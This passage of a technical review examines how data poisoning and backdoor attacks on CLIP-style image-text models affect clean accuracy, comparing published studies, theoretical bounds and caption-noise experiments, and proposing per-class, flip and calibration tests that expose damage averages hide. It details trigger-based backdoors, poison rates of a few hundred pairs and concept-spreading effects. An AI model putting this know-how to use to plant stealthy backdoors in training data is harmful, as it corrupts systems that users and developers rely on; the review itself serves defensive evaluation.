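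The ResNet-50 results seem to confirm this. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the BadCLIP model scored 58.6%, at least 0.9 points above every other poisoned model. But Liang and colleagues had trained and released that model themselves, using Bansal and colleagues' lower learning rate. At that rate, a plain noise patch had already given almost the same accuracy, 58.4%.

The comparison on ViT-B/32 is fairer because Singh and colleagues optimised the patch with the BadCLIP code and then trained the model on the same schedule as the others. The optimised patch's lead over the next best trigger shrank to 0.1 points. In Liang and colleagues' own experiments, plain blended noise had the highest clean accuracy. The optimised trigger may still have a small advantage, but most of the gap on ResNet-50 probably comes from the gentler training.

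### The studies side by side

Each range in the table covers all the attacks in its row. "Tuned" means the study started from a released checkpoint. Where there is no control, the score without poison is the released checkpoint's score.

| Study | Encoder and training data | Poison rate | Clean control | Clean score without poison | Clean score with poison | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
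| Carlini and Terzis | ResNet-50, from scratch on 3 or 15 million pairs | 0.0001% to 0.05% | Implied, no scores | Not printed | Not printed | 40% with three pairs (targeted), 50% at 0.01% (backdoor) |
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50, from scratch on 3 million pairs | 0.05% | None reported | Not printed | 18.3% to 19.3% (ImageNet) | 83.6% to 99.9% |
| Yao and colleagues | ResNet-50, from scratch on 1 million Conceptual Captions pairs | 0.01% to 0.084% | Yes, one run | 33.4% | 31.5% to 34.7% (Conceptual Captions) | 62.5% to 95.8% (targeted), 64.4% to 98.7% (backdoor, Hit@1) |
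| Yao and colleagues | ResNet-50, from scratch on 1 million YFCC pairs | 0.01% to 0.084% | Yes, one run | 11.0% | 9.0% to 10.6% (Conceptual Captions) | 66.7% to 91.7% (targeted), 50.5% to 79.1% (backdoor, Hit@1) |
| Yang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, tuned on Flickr-PASCAL | 0.08% to 0.16% | Yes, one run | 97.1% (image search, Hit@10) | 95.4% to 97.3% | 55.2% to 97.6% (Hit@10) |
| Yang and colleagues | ViT-B/32, tuned on COCO | 0.24% to 0.52% | Yes, one run | 83.6% (image search, Hit@10) | 85.9% to 86.6% | 51.6% to 78.4% (Hit@10) |
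| Liang and colleagues | ResNet-50, tuned on 500,000 pairs | 0.3% | None with the same tuning | 59.6% (checkpoint) | 58.6% (ImageNet) | 98.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50, tuned on 400,000 pairs | 0.5% | None with the same tuning | 59.6% (checkpoint) | 56.9% to 57.7% (ImageNet) | 85.7% to 99.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32, same data | 0.5% | None | Not printed | 58.6% to 59.9% (ImageNet) | 50.9% to 99.8% |
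| Singh and colleagues | SigLIP ViT-B/16, same recipe | 0.5% | None | Not printed | 74.7% and 74.8% (ImageNet) | 99.4% and 99.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-L/14, stronger recipe | 1% | None | Not printed | 73.5% and 73.7% (ImageNet) | 100% and 99.3% |

No row shows a drop of more than three points in clean accuracy, so a collapse is unlikely under these recipes. A loss of about one point is still quite possible. The only rows with a reported control use a single clean run each, and the direction of the effect differs between them.

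### Architecture and model size

The studies don't show whether the side effect on clean accuracy depends on the architecture. Only Singh and colleagues poisoned several encoders in a similar way, and they trained no clean controls, so the closest comparison is with the released checkpoints. Their poisoned ResNet-50 models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points below the released version. The released ViT-L/14 is presumably the model for which Radford and colleagues reported 76.2%. If so, the poisoned versions scored 2.5 to 2.7 points lower.

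ViT-L/14 and the ResNet-50 models had similar drops in accuracy, but their training differed. ViT-L/14 got twice the poison rate and eight epochs instead of five, because the shorter training didn't bring both attacks above 95%. With equal training, a large model might well lose less accuracy than a small one. However, ViT-L/14's drop of 2.6 points from 76.2% means about 11% more errors, while the ResNet-50 models made only 5% to 7% more (calculated). These figures don't settle whether larger models are affected more or less, and clean fine-tuning may explain most of both drops.

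The best data on the effect of model size alone measure attack success rather than clean accuracy. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with 1 million to 30 million parameters and found the larger ones easier to backdoor. The smallest never learned the backdoor, a 5-million-parameter model learned it in some runs, and the largest learned it every time. Carlini and Terzis had eight models per setting, enough for a rough estimate of clean accuracy, but they reported only how similar the trigger made the images' embeddings. Yang and colleagues compared three CLIP encoders, also only by attack success.

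### Poison rate

Four of the studies varied the poison rate but reported only its effect on attack success. Bansal and colleagues trained models with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs in 3 million, and attack success rose from 95.3% to 99.9%. They also put 1,500 poisoned pairs into training sets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs, and attack success barely changed. Measuring the clean accuracy of the five models in these two experiments would have shown, at least roughly, whether more poison lowers clean accuracy further, although the smaller training sets would have needed their own unpoisoned controls.

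Carlini and Terzis also found that an attack with 300 poisoned images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. The number of poisoned examples may therefore be a better measure of an attack's strength than their share of the data. It is unknown whether the same is true of the effect on clean accuracy. It might not be, because 300 poisoned pairs make up a far larger share of the smaller dataset.

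Yao and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against the number of poisoned examples and report a minimal effect. However, their vertical axis runs from 0% to 100% because the same chart also shows attack success. A one-point loss takes up a hundredth of the chart's height, so the plots rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a loss of the size shown in their accuracy table.

That table shows no steady trend with poison rate either. Averaged over both datasets, the word backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points at a poison rate of 0.01%, the sentence backdoor by 0.4 points at about 0.025%, and the targeted attack by 1.7 points at 0.084%. The attacks also differ in type, so the poison rate is only one possible reason for the differences. Similarly, the larger loss that Yang and colleagues found with two target classes may not be due to the poison rate, because adding the second class doubled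 both the poison rate and the number of concepts under attack.

Comparing the studies casts doubt on the hypothesis that accuracy loss grows in proportion to the poison rate. If it did, the 1.7-point loss that Yao and colleagues measured at 0.084% would become about 10 points at the 0.5% that Singh and colleagues used. Singh and colleagues' ResNet-50 models ended no more than 2.7 points below the checkpoint, including any harm from the fine-tuning. Either the loss levels off as the poison rate rises, or training from scratch is much more sensitive to poison than fine-tuning a trained model, or a good part of the loss that Yao and colleagues measured was due to chance. Training the same model at several poison rates, including zero, with several seeds at each, would distinguish these explanations.

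## Why average accuracy usually holds, and when it falls

The poisoned CLIP-style models scored at most about three points below the score without poison, and fine-tuning may explain part of that gap. We would expect a small loss because poisoned pairs supply very little of the training signal, and a trigger lets the model treat them differently from ordinary pairs. Clean accuracy can fall further when poisoned pairs supply more of the signal or when the model can't use a trigger to separate them from ordinary pairs.

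### The poison's share of the training signal

Carlini and Terzis trained in batches of 1,024 pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. Over 30 epochs, the model processes poisoned pairs 9,000 times and clean pairs 90 million times (calculated). At the same poison rate, a batch of 32,768, the size OpenAI used for CLIP, would contain about three poisoned pairs, but their share would still be 0.01%.

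The share of pairs is only a rough guide to the share of the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that each training step makes to the weights. Pairs that the model has already learned contribute little. Let $p_{jk}$ be the share that image j gives to caption k in the contrastive loss. For the half of the loss that compares captions for each image, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \langle I_j,T_k\rangle}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\big(p_{jk}-\mathbf{1}[j=k]\big)$$

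Training therefore pulls an image towards its own caption with a strength proportional to $1-p_{jj}$, and pushes it away from every other caption k in proportion to $p_{jk}$. As an invented example, suppose clean pairs have reached an average $p_{jj}$ of 0.9, while a poisoned pair is still near zero. The pull on the poisoned pair is then ten times as strong as on a typical clean one, so the poison accounts for about 0.1% of the total pull, instead of the 0.01% it would have if every pair were pulled equally. That is still very little, and it fades once the model has learned the trigger.

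Such a small share of poisoned pairs can teach the model a backdoor because they all link the same pattern to the same concept. Ordinary images hardly ever contain that pattern, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the link.

### How the trigger separates poisoned images

A low poison rate doesn't fully explain why clean accuracy holds, because the poison can be a large share of the data about one concept. Bansal and colleagues added 1,500 false banana captions to Conceptual Captions. The dataset has at least 1,500 real ones, since another of their attacks used that many, so up to half of the banana captions may have been false. Every false pair had the trigger in its image, which distinguished it from the real pairs. Without that difference, training might have badly distorted the model's representation of bananas.

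The poisoned model's embeddings depended strongly on whether an image contained the trigger. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. A clean image and its copy with the trigger were 0.4 apart in a clean model and 1.62 apart in the poisoned one. Carlini and Terzis found that the trigger also made the embeddings of different images more similar. Two random images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but this rose to 0.78 when both had the trigger in a model trained on data that was 0.01% poisoned.

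The distance of 1.62 is between two images within one model, so it can't show whether the clean images stayed where a clean model would have put them. Repairing the same model offers some indirect evidence. The repair moved the triggered images back towards their originals, reducing the distance to 0.57, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 18.33% to 18.14%. But the repair also involved training on 100,000 clean pairs, which could have hidden a small change in either direction.

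### Spare capacity

In a simple model, a backdoor can have no side effect. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) considers a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. The paper assumes that the clean data never vary along some direction u. In images, this could be a pixel that is always black.

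Split the weights into a part a at right angles to u and an amount b along u. A clean input x has no component along u, so its score is $a\cdot x$. If the poisoned example consists only of r units along u, its score is $br$. The training loss then splits into two separate parts:

$$\Big[\tfrac12\|a\|^2+C\sum_{\text{clean}}\max(0,\,1-y\,a\cdot x)\Big]+\Big[\tfrac12 b^2+C\max(0,\,1-br)\Big]$$

Here y is the correct answer, coded as 1 or −1, and C sets how much errors count compared with the size of the weights. The first bracket is the loss of a model trained without the poison, so training produces the same a. The second bracket trains the backdoor and depends only on b, which doesn't affect the output on clean inputs. The poisoned and clean models therefore give identical answers on all clean data.

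Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an extra input that was zero in every clean example. On 100 test samples, the two models' outputs agreed to two decimal places. The experiment confirms the algebra, but since they built the unused direction themselves, it doesn't show how often real images contain such a direction.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, extend the idea to other types of model with memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a model could label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. If a linear classifier takes d-dimensional inputs but ordinary data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. If ordinary data fill a solid region around the classifier's boundary, the capacity can be zero, because moving the boundary at all changes the answer for some ordinary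 inputs.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of atypical inputs a class of models can label arbitrarily while still classifying clean data correctly. It proves that a backdoor attack can succeed while keeping good performance on clean data if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and that no such attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the size of the clean dataset, which fits Carlini and Terzis's finding that 300 poisoned images worked as well among 3 million as among 50,000.

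The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and each makes up at least 2% of the data.
- Some available model classifies all ordinary data correctly.
- Training finds a model with the fewest possible errors on the training set.
- The trigger doesn't change an input's true label.

Carlini and Terzis found that larger CLIP models are easier to backdoor. This is consistent with the idea that backdoors need spare capacity, but it doesn't test whether spare capacity also protects clean accuracy.

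### Bounds on the damage to clean predictions

Other theoretical work estimates how large the harm to clean predictions could be. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a model's risk, which is the average gap between its predictions and those of an ideal predictor. Their attacker shifts a share ρ of the inputs by a fixed amount η, the trigger, and gives them all the same label. If the trigger is large enough, then

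$$r_{\text{clean}}\ \le\ \frac{r_{\text{mixed}}}{1-\rho}+\frac{C}{(1-\rho)^{\alpha}}\Big[\max_i h_i\big(\|\eta\|/4\big)\Big]^{\alpha}$$

The first r is the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs, and the second is its risk on the mix of clean and poisoned inputs. C and α describe how smoothly the loss changes, and this C is unrelated to the C of the linear model. $h_i$ is the share of clean inputs in class i that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average, measured along the trigger's direction.

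The fraction 1/(1 − ρ) comes from averaging. Clean inputs make up 1 − ρ of the mix, so a model can't have a high risk on them and a low risk overall unless ρ is large. For one poisoned example with no overlap to account for, Peinemann and colleagues keep only this fraction. With k poisoned examples among n, their factor is 1/(1 − k/n).

| Poison rate | Factor (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0001 |
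| 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

At the rates in the CLIP experiments, the factor makes almost no difference. The second term, which measures overlap between clean and poisoned inputs, matters more. If clean inputs follow a bell curve along the trigger's direction, $h_i$ works out to 32% for a trigger four standard deviations long, 4.6% for eight and 0.3% for twelve. Faint triggers could therefore reduce clean accuracy more than conspicuous ones.

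Wang and colleagues tested how the faintness of a trigger affects ordinary image classifiers. They placed a square patch in the corner of training images and varied its pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. With a ResNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy was 89% at a pixel value of 3 and 99% at 30. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was 90% at 15 and 93% at 30. The attack also worked less well with the fainter patches.

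Clean accuracy clearly depends on the poison here, although the table lists no clean model and no spread between runs. The same effect hasn't shown up in CLIP. In Singh and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, faint stripes and visible patches led to almost the same clean accuracy. The stripes covered the whole image, so the model may have detected them easily despite their faintness.

The bounds are less reassuring than their small factors suggest. They compare the poisoned model with an ideal predictor, not with a clean control. Wang and colleagues also assume that the risk on mixed data shrinks at the same rate as a clean model's risk on clean data, which is close to assuming that the poison doesn't harm learning. Their definition of a successful attack allows the two models' risks to differ by a constant factor, so a poisoned model with twice the clean model's risk could qualify.

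*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) derives upper limits on the error for attacks that leave the labels correct, but acknowledges that these limits don't account for the training process. In its CIFAR-10 experiments with 1% poison, five triggers had attack success rates from 12% to 59%, while clean accuracy was 91% or 92% for each.

### Where contrastive training breaks the assumptions

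These results cover models that label each example separately. In CLIP's loss, examples interact because each caption in a batch is also a wrong answer for every other image. Training therefore pushes the other 1,023 images in a batch away from a poisoned caption about a banana, each in proportion to the share $p_{jk}$ that the model assigns to that caption for that image.

For most images this share is tiny. With invented numbers, the banana caption's share might be 0.001 for a picture of a dog but 0.4 for a real picture of a banana. The push therefore falls mainly on real pictures of bananas. The poisoned caption reads like any other banana caption, so no trigger keeps the push from affecting them.

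The effect is probably small at low poison rates, because clean data cause it too. When a batch contains two real banana pairs, training pushes each image away from the other's caption. With 1,500 real banana captions and 300 poisoned ones in 3 million pairs, a banana image would share a batch with another real banana caption about 15 times in 30 epochs and with a poisoned one about three times (calculated for batches of 1,024). With 1,500 poisoned captions, each would happen about 15 times. SigLIP's loss scores each pairing separately, but it also counts a real banana image paired with a poisoned banana caption as a mismatch.

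Poisoning can also affect how clean images are classified by changing the text encoder. As Carlini and Terzis point out, training can bring a poisoned pair together by moving the image's embedding, the caption's, or both. If the caption embeddings move, the vector for the class "banana" may move with them, and zero-shot classification compares every clean image with that vector.

Several other assumptions fail as well:

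- CLIP learns thousands of concepts, most of them rare, so the classes are nowhere near balanced.
- Web captions are often wrong or vague, and no model matches all of them correctly.
- Some triggers warp the image or appear in the caption, and neither amounts to adding a fixed shift to the input.
- The bounds apply to new clean inputs of the same kind as the training data, whereas ImageNet's photographs and class descriptions differ from web images and captions.

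The theory therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that poisoning lowers CLIP's average accuracy only slightly. The size of the drop may depend especially on how the test data differ from the training data, since wrong captions can affect familiar and unfamiliar images differently.

### Random caption noise

Experiments with randomly mismatched captions show how much false text a contrastive model can tolerate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the captions in YFCC's 15 million image-caption pairs with captions from other pairs, then trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the results. Even the lowest nonzero rate, 5%, is ten times the poison rate that Singh and colleagues used, and it produces about 750,000 false captions.

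They then trained linear probes on the frozen image encoders. On 14 datasets where the probe's training and test images came from the same source, average accuracy rose slightly with 5% or 10% noise and fell with more. In the other tests, the probe trained on one kind of image and classified another, for example real photographs and then sketches, or ImageNet and then six variants of it. Accuracy on these tests fell at 5% noise and kept falling as the noise increased.

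*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found the same pattern after adding a vision transformer and a second set of captioned images, CC12M. It also tested object detection and other ways of adapting the model.

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues measured how the image embeddings spread over the available directions. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ of the table of embeddings gives the strength of one main direction. From these values they computed

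$$\text{SVE}=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i,\qquad \text{LSVR}=-\log q_1,\qquad q_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

where $q_1$ belongs to the strongest direction. With two directions of strength 9 and 1, the first measure is 0.33 and the second 0.11. With equal strengths, both are 0.69 (calculated). More caption noise raised both measures, so the embeddings relied less on their strongest direction and used more of the others.

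Chen and colleagues argue that a few more directions help the model separate similar classes, but that beyond some point it uses the extra directions to memorise noise. They also link the weakening of the strongest direction to the losses on unfamiliar images. The evidence is mostly correlational, though their tuning method, which adjusts the singular values, improved accuracy on both kinds of test.

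A poisoning study that reported only a linear probe on familiar data could therefore miss a loss of robustness, or even report a gain. The noise experiment can't show whether the same happens at 0.5% false captions, because it tested no noise rates between 0% and 5%. The probes also don't test the text encoder, which learns from the same mismatched pairs.

Wrong captions chosen at random are spread over many concepts, whereas an attacker's false captions usually name the same one. As an invented example, suppose a model learned which of 1,000 possible captions most often goes with pictures of sheep. If 90% of the pictures had wrong captions chosen at random, each wrong caption would appear on only about 0.1% of them, so the model would still learn the correct caption from the remaining 10%. If the wrong captions were all the same, the model would learn the wrong one once it appeared on more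 than half of the pictures.

| Sheep pictures with a wrong caption | Correct caption | Most common wrong caption, if random | Most common wrong caption, if all say "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.03% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.06% | 60% |

When caption errors are random, the correct caption can remain the most common by a wide margin even if most captions are wrong. But if every false caption is "aeroplane", that becomes the most common caption once more than half are false. A model's tolerance of random noise therefore can't be used to set a safe poison rate for an attack on one concept.

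### High poison rates and many targets

A high poison rate need not lower clean accuracy if the poisoned inputs are easy to tell apart from clean ones. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 training points from two classes, with 20% poisoned, and repeated each setting 20 times. The error on clean points stayed fairly stable across trigger sizes and directions, but it was larger when the trigger moved points from the target class towards the other class, where they could land among clean points with the opposite label. Each point had only two input numbers, and predictions were made by averaging the labels of nearby points, so only the general pattern is likely to carry over to CLIP.

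Their theory also sets a lower limit on the damage. When a model fits the mixed data well, this limit grows with the poison rate and with the density of ordinary inputs near the poisoned ones. A high rate is therefore most harmful when the poison looks like ordinary data. False captions on unaltered pictures of sheep are an extreme case, because no trigger separates the poisoned pairs from the clean ones.

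Poisoned pairs add up when attacks target several concepts. If each target needs 300 pairs, 100 targets need 30,000, or 1% of a dataset of 3 million, and 1,000 targets need 10% (calculated). More targets also affect more classes, and their false captions conflict with more of the real ones.

Manoj and Blum prove that a memorization capacity of k is enough to hold k backdoors with different triggers at once. Large networks may have room for many, but the theorem doesn't cover targeted poisoning without triggers. Yang and colleagues saw a drop when they attacked two concepts instead of one, which is consistent with a difference between the two kinds of attack, although a single control is weak evidence for it.

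### Small training sets

In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, 300 poisoned pairs make up 0.6%, or about six in every batch of 1,024. The attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, so adding clean data does not help the attacker, but it may improve clean accuracy.

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the upper bound on clean error is inversely proportional to the number of clean examples, so halving the clean set doubles the bound. A model trained without poison would also be worse with less data, so the larger bound doesn't show that the poison itself does more harm in a small dataset.

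Peinemann and colleagues added one poisoned example to each of seven training sets with about 1,000 to 50,000 examples and averaged the results over ten random splits. They conclude that the attack didn't significantly increase the error on clean data, but report a modest loss of performance in some cases. They tested linear models and small networks, some trained on tables of measurements rather than pictures.

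Their result may exaggerate the influence of a single example on CLIP. In a linear model, an example with very large input values can affect the fitted model much more than a typical one, and some of their poisoned examples were larger than any clean one. Image files limit the range of pixel values, and CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so a single pair can't dominate training in the same way.

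### Availability poisoning and unlearnable data

Availability poisoning removes the protection that the trigger gives to clean accuracy. When an attacker adds a predictive pattern to every training image, the model can lower its loss by learning the pattern and ignoring the content. Ordinary test images lack the pattern, so a model that relied on it would have little else to use. As the poison rate ρ approaches 100%, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) grows without limit, so the bound permits almost any amount of harm. This is consistent with how these attacks usually work, which is by altering the whole training set.

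People can also use poisoning to protect their own pictures. Before publishing the images, they make small changes to them, and sometimes to the captions, so that a model trained on them learns little that helps it on other data. Researchers call such data unlearnable. For a contrastive model, the changes have to create an easy link between each image and its caption. The model can then match the training pairs without learning what the pictures show, and the training loss may look normal.

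The effect on average clean accuracy depends on how much of the developer's data the owner controls. If protected pictures make up 1% of a web dataset, the model still learns from the other 99%. It may be no less accurate than if the developer had never collected the protected pictures, an outcome that would satisfy most owners.

An evaluator can measure this by training one model on all the original pictures, a second on the dataset without the owner's pictures, and a third on the dataset with the protected versions. Suppose they score 60%, 58% and 58% (invented numbers). The protection lowered accuracy by two points compared with the original pictures. It worked as intended, because the model trained on the protected pictures did no better than the one trained without the owner's pictures. If the third model scored 55% instead, the protected pictures would also have interfered with what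 it learned from everyone else's data.

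## Finding losses that the average hides

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a model that gets every image of one class wrong loses at most 0.1 points of overall accuracy. The loss is usually smaller. If the control classified 60% of that class correctly, the poisoned model can lose only those 30 correct answers, or 0.06 points. An attack could reduce accuracy to zero on eight such classes and still stay within a margin of half a point.

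Losses hidden by the average matter most in targeted poisoning, because the errors fall on clean images or captions of the chosen concept. When Yang and colleagues paired sheep captions with aeroplane pictures, overall Hit@10 for image search was only 0.3 points below the control's. But 93.6% of the sheep captions had an aeroplane among their first ten results, compared with 3.2% in the released checkpoint. An aeroplane came first for 28% of them (21% on average over five repeats), so the correct sheep picture came first for at most 72%. Hit@10 hides most of this because the sheep picture can still be among the ten. Sheep captions are also only 5% of the test, so if the whole drop fell on them, their Hit@10 would be six points lower (calculated).

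### The attacked class and the attacker's label

The evaluator should look first at the class under attack and at the class whose label the attacker wants the model to give. Each class needs two scores:

$$\text{recall}_c=\frac{\text{images of class } c \text{ with label } c}{\text{images of class } c}\qquad\text{precision}_c=\frac{\text{images of class } c \text{ with label } c}{\text{all images with label } c}$$

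Here "label" means the model's answer. Recall is the model's accuracy on examples of one class, and precision is how often the model is right when it gives that class as its label.

Suppose an attacker pairs pictures of sheep with captions about aeroplanes. The table uses invented numbers to show the control model's answers, then the poisoned model's, for 100 test images per class.

| True class | "Sheep" | "Goat" | "Aeroplane" | "Bird" |
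|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 80 → 60 | 18 → 16 | 1 → 23 | 1 → 1 |
| Goat | 20 → 12 | 78 → 85 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Aeroplane | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 93 | 20 → 7 |
| Bird | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 8 | 90 → 90 |

Both models get 328 of 400 images right, so clean accuracy stays at 82%. Recall for sheep falls from 80% to 60%. Recall for aeroplanes rises from 80% to 93%, but precision falls from 89% to 74%, because 23 of the 126 images the model now labels as aeroplanes are sheep. Results for goats improve as a by-product, because the model predicts "sheep" less often and so mistakes fewer goats for sheep.

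Which class an attack harms also depends on the task. The attack by Yang and colleagues damages searches for sheep, but in zero-shot classification it would instead put aeroplane pictures at risk of the wrong label. Checking both classes in both tasks is safest.

Fifty images per class are enough to detect a collapse in recall, but not much smaller losses. The table gives the calculated number of images needed for an 80% chance of detecting a loss at the 5% significance level, if the control's recall is 60%.

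| Loss of recall | If the models' errors are unrelated | If exactly one model is right on 20% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 95 | about 40 |
| 10 points | about 385 | about 155 |
| 5 points | about 1,530 | about 625 |

ImageNet's training set is a convenient source of more images, with up to 1,300 per class. Using it for a zero-shot test is fair as long as neither model was tuned on it.

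Per-class scores, like the average, need to be compared with those of a clean model, because an unpoisoned model can also have 0% recall on some classes. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, tested an unpoisoned CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. With class names alone as descriptions, it scored 64.1% on ImageNet overall and 0% on ten of the classes. The template "A photo of a ..." raised the overall score to 66.8% and the average of the ten worst classes to 3.2%. Averaging many templates raised the overall score to 68.2%, but the average of the ten worst classes fell to 1.2%.

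An evaluator who doesn't know which class the attacker chose has to check all 1,000, and some will look damaged by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, each class has to be tested at a significance threshold of 0.005%. To reach that threshold in an exact version of McNemar's test, the poisoned model would have to misclassify 16 of a class's 50 images that the clean model got right, while correcting none of the clean model's errors (calculated). A more sensitive method is to use the 50 images to shortlist suspicious classes and retest only those on fresh images.

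### Similar classes

Damage to one concept may spread to others close to it. To check, the evaluator takes a set N of classes whose descriptions lie closest to the attacked class in the control's embedding space, and averages the loss over them:

$$L_N=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\big(\text{recall}_c^{\text{control}}-\text{recall}_c^{\text{poisoned}}\big)$$

Ten neighbouring classes provide 500 ImageNet images. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is two percentage points, so the test will usually detect a loss of about six points. A loss that is large for the nearest classes and shrinks with distance is a bad result.

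The clearest measurement of such spreading comes from image generators. *Nightshade (2023)* describes a poisoning attack that makes a text-to-image model draw the wrong thing for a chosen word, such as a cat for "dog". The attack used 200 poisoned samples against the generator SD-XL and also affected "puppy" and "husky", which the attacker had not targeted. The distances below are between concepts in the model's text embedding space.

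| Distance from the attacked concept | Number of concepts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 96% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 94% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 79% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 36% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% |

Averaged over all 2,000 concepts, the rate is 6.6% (calculated), only slightly above the 5% for unrelated concepts, even though the attack usually succeeds on 19 of the 2,000. With 300 samples, the rate at distances of 6 to 9 rose to 55%. These figures can't be applied to CLIP, which learns a different task, but they are a good reason to run the same test on it.

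An evaluator who has the poisoned captions can use them, as well as closeness in the embedding space, to pick neighbours. Carlini and Terzis collected some of their false captions by searching the training data for the label's name, and the search for "basketball" also returned a caption about a basketball hoop. The evaluator should add any other class the captions mention to the list of neighbours.

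### Clean images that wrongly get the attacker's label

A backdoor has no single attacked class, since the trigger is meant to work on any picture. The label to watch is the attacker's, for example "banana". For a label t, the false-label rate on clean images is

$$F_t=\frac{\text{clean images of other classes with label } t}{\text{clean images of other classes}}$$

ImageNet has 49,950 test images outside any given class, enough to count even rare false labels. If a model gave none of them that class's label, its true false-label rate would be below about 0.006%, with 95% confidence. In an invented example, the control wrongly answers "banana" for 10 images and the poisoned model for 60, while both recognise 40 of the 50 real bananas. The difference is about six standard errors. Precision for "banana" falls from 80% to 40%, but the 50 extra errors lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

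Extra captions about one class could cause exactly this pattern. The false banana captions in a backdoor attack come with pictures of all sorts of things. If the model doesn't attribute the link entirely to the trigger, the description "a photo of a banana" may move slightly closer to pictures in general. Let $s_c$ be an image's similarity to the description of class c, and suppose the poison adds a small amount β to the similarity for t. The model then answers t whenever

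$$s_t+\beta>\max_{c\neq t}s_c$$

A positive β can change other answers to t but not the reverse, so recall for t and the number of images wrongly labelled t can only rise or stay the same. Precision falls if the new t answers are right less often than the old ones. This is likely on ImageNet, where 999 of every 1,000 images belong to other classes. In the sheep example, the model gave 36 more "aeroplane" answers, and 13 of them were right.

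The effect may be smaller, because a more common caption also serves more often as a wrong answer in CLIP's loss, which pushes other images away from it. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data? (2024)* found that how often a class appears in CLIP's training data correlates only weakly with how accurately the models recognise it and how often they predict it. But the captions in that comparison were mostly accurate. False captions attach the class name to unrelated pictures, so the result doesn't rule out a shift caused by poison.

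### Answers that flipped

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many images. Let b and c be the numbers of images that only the control and only the poisoned model get right, as in McNemar's test, and d the number that both get wrong with different labels. The share of answers that changed is

$$\text{Flips}=\frac{b+c+d}{m}$$

In the sheep example, b and c are equal and each is at least 20, so the answers for at least 40 of the 400 images changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. McNemar's test still gives a z of zero because b and c are equal.

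Two models trained on clean data also disagree on some answers, so a second clean control again provides the baseline. If the clean models differ on 10% of answers and the poisoned model differs from them on 12%, detecting the increase takes about 3,800 images per comparison (calculated, ignoring variation between runs), and ImageNet has more than enough.

The direction of the flips is often more informative than their number. Flips between two clean models should be scattered over many pairs of classes, mostly similar ones. Clustered flips are a bad sign, for example when dozens of pictures move from "sheep" to "aeroplane", or from many different labels to "banana". Sorting the flips by old and new label takes a few lines of code and can point to the attacked class when the evaluator doesn't know it.

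### Confidence and calibration

Poisoning can also change how sure a model is without changing its answers. The usual measure of confidence is the top class's softmax share. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To test this, the evaluator sorts the answers into K groups by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{m}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k-\text{mean confidence}_k\big|$$

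where $n_k$ is the number of answers in group k. The accuracy of a group of 100 answers has a standard error of up to five points, and a group of 1,000 brings this down to 1.6. Each model should use the temperature it learned, since that is what users will get. It is worth repeating the test with one temperature for both, because a change in temperature alone alters every confidence value.

This average can also hide a damaged class. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, and 100 of them are "aeroplane", the attacker's label. If 50 of those 100 are right and 750 of the other 900 are right, accuracy across all 1,000 is 80% and the calibration error is zero. The evaluator should therefore compute the error separately for answers with the attacker's label. In this example it is 30 points, which is a bad result for anyone whose software acts automatically on confident answers.

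A single class usually has too few images for a calibration test. Shao and colleagues propose a measure that makes better use of them, the class-wise matching margin:

$$M_c=\bar s_{cc}-\max_{j\neq c}\bar s_{cj}$$

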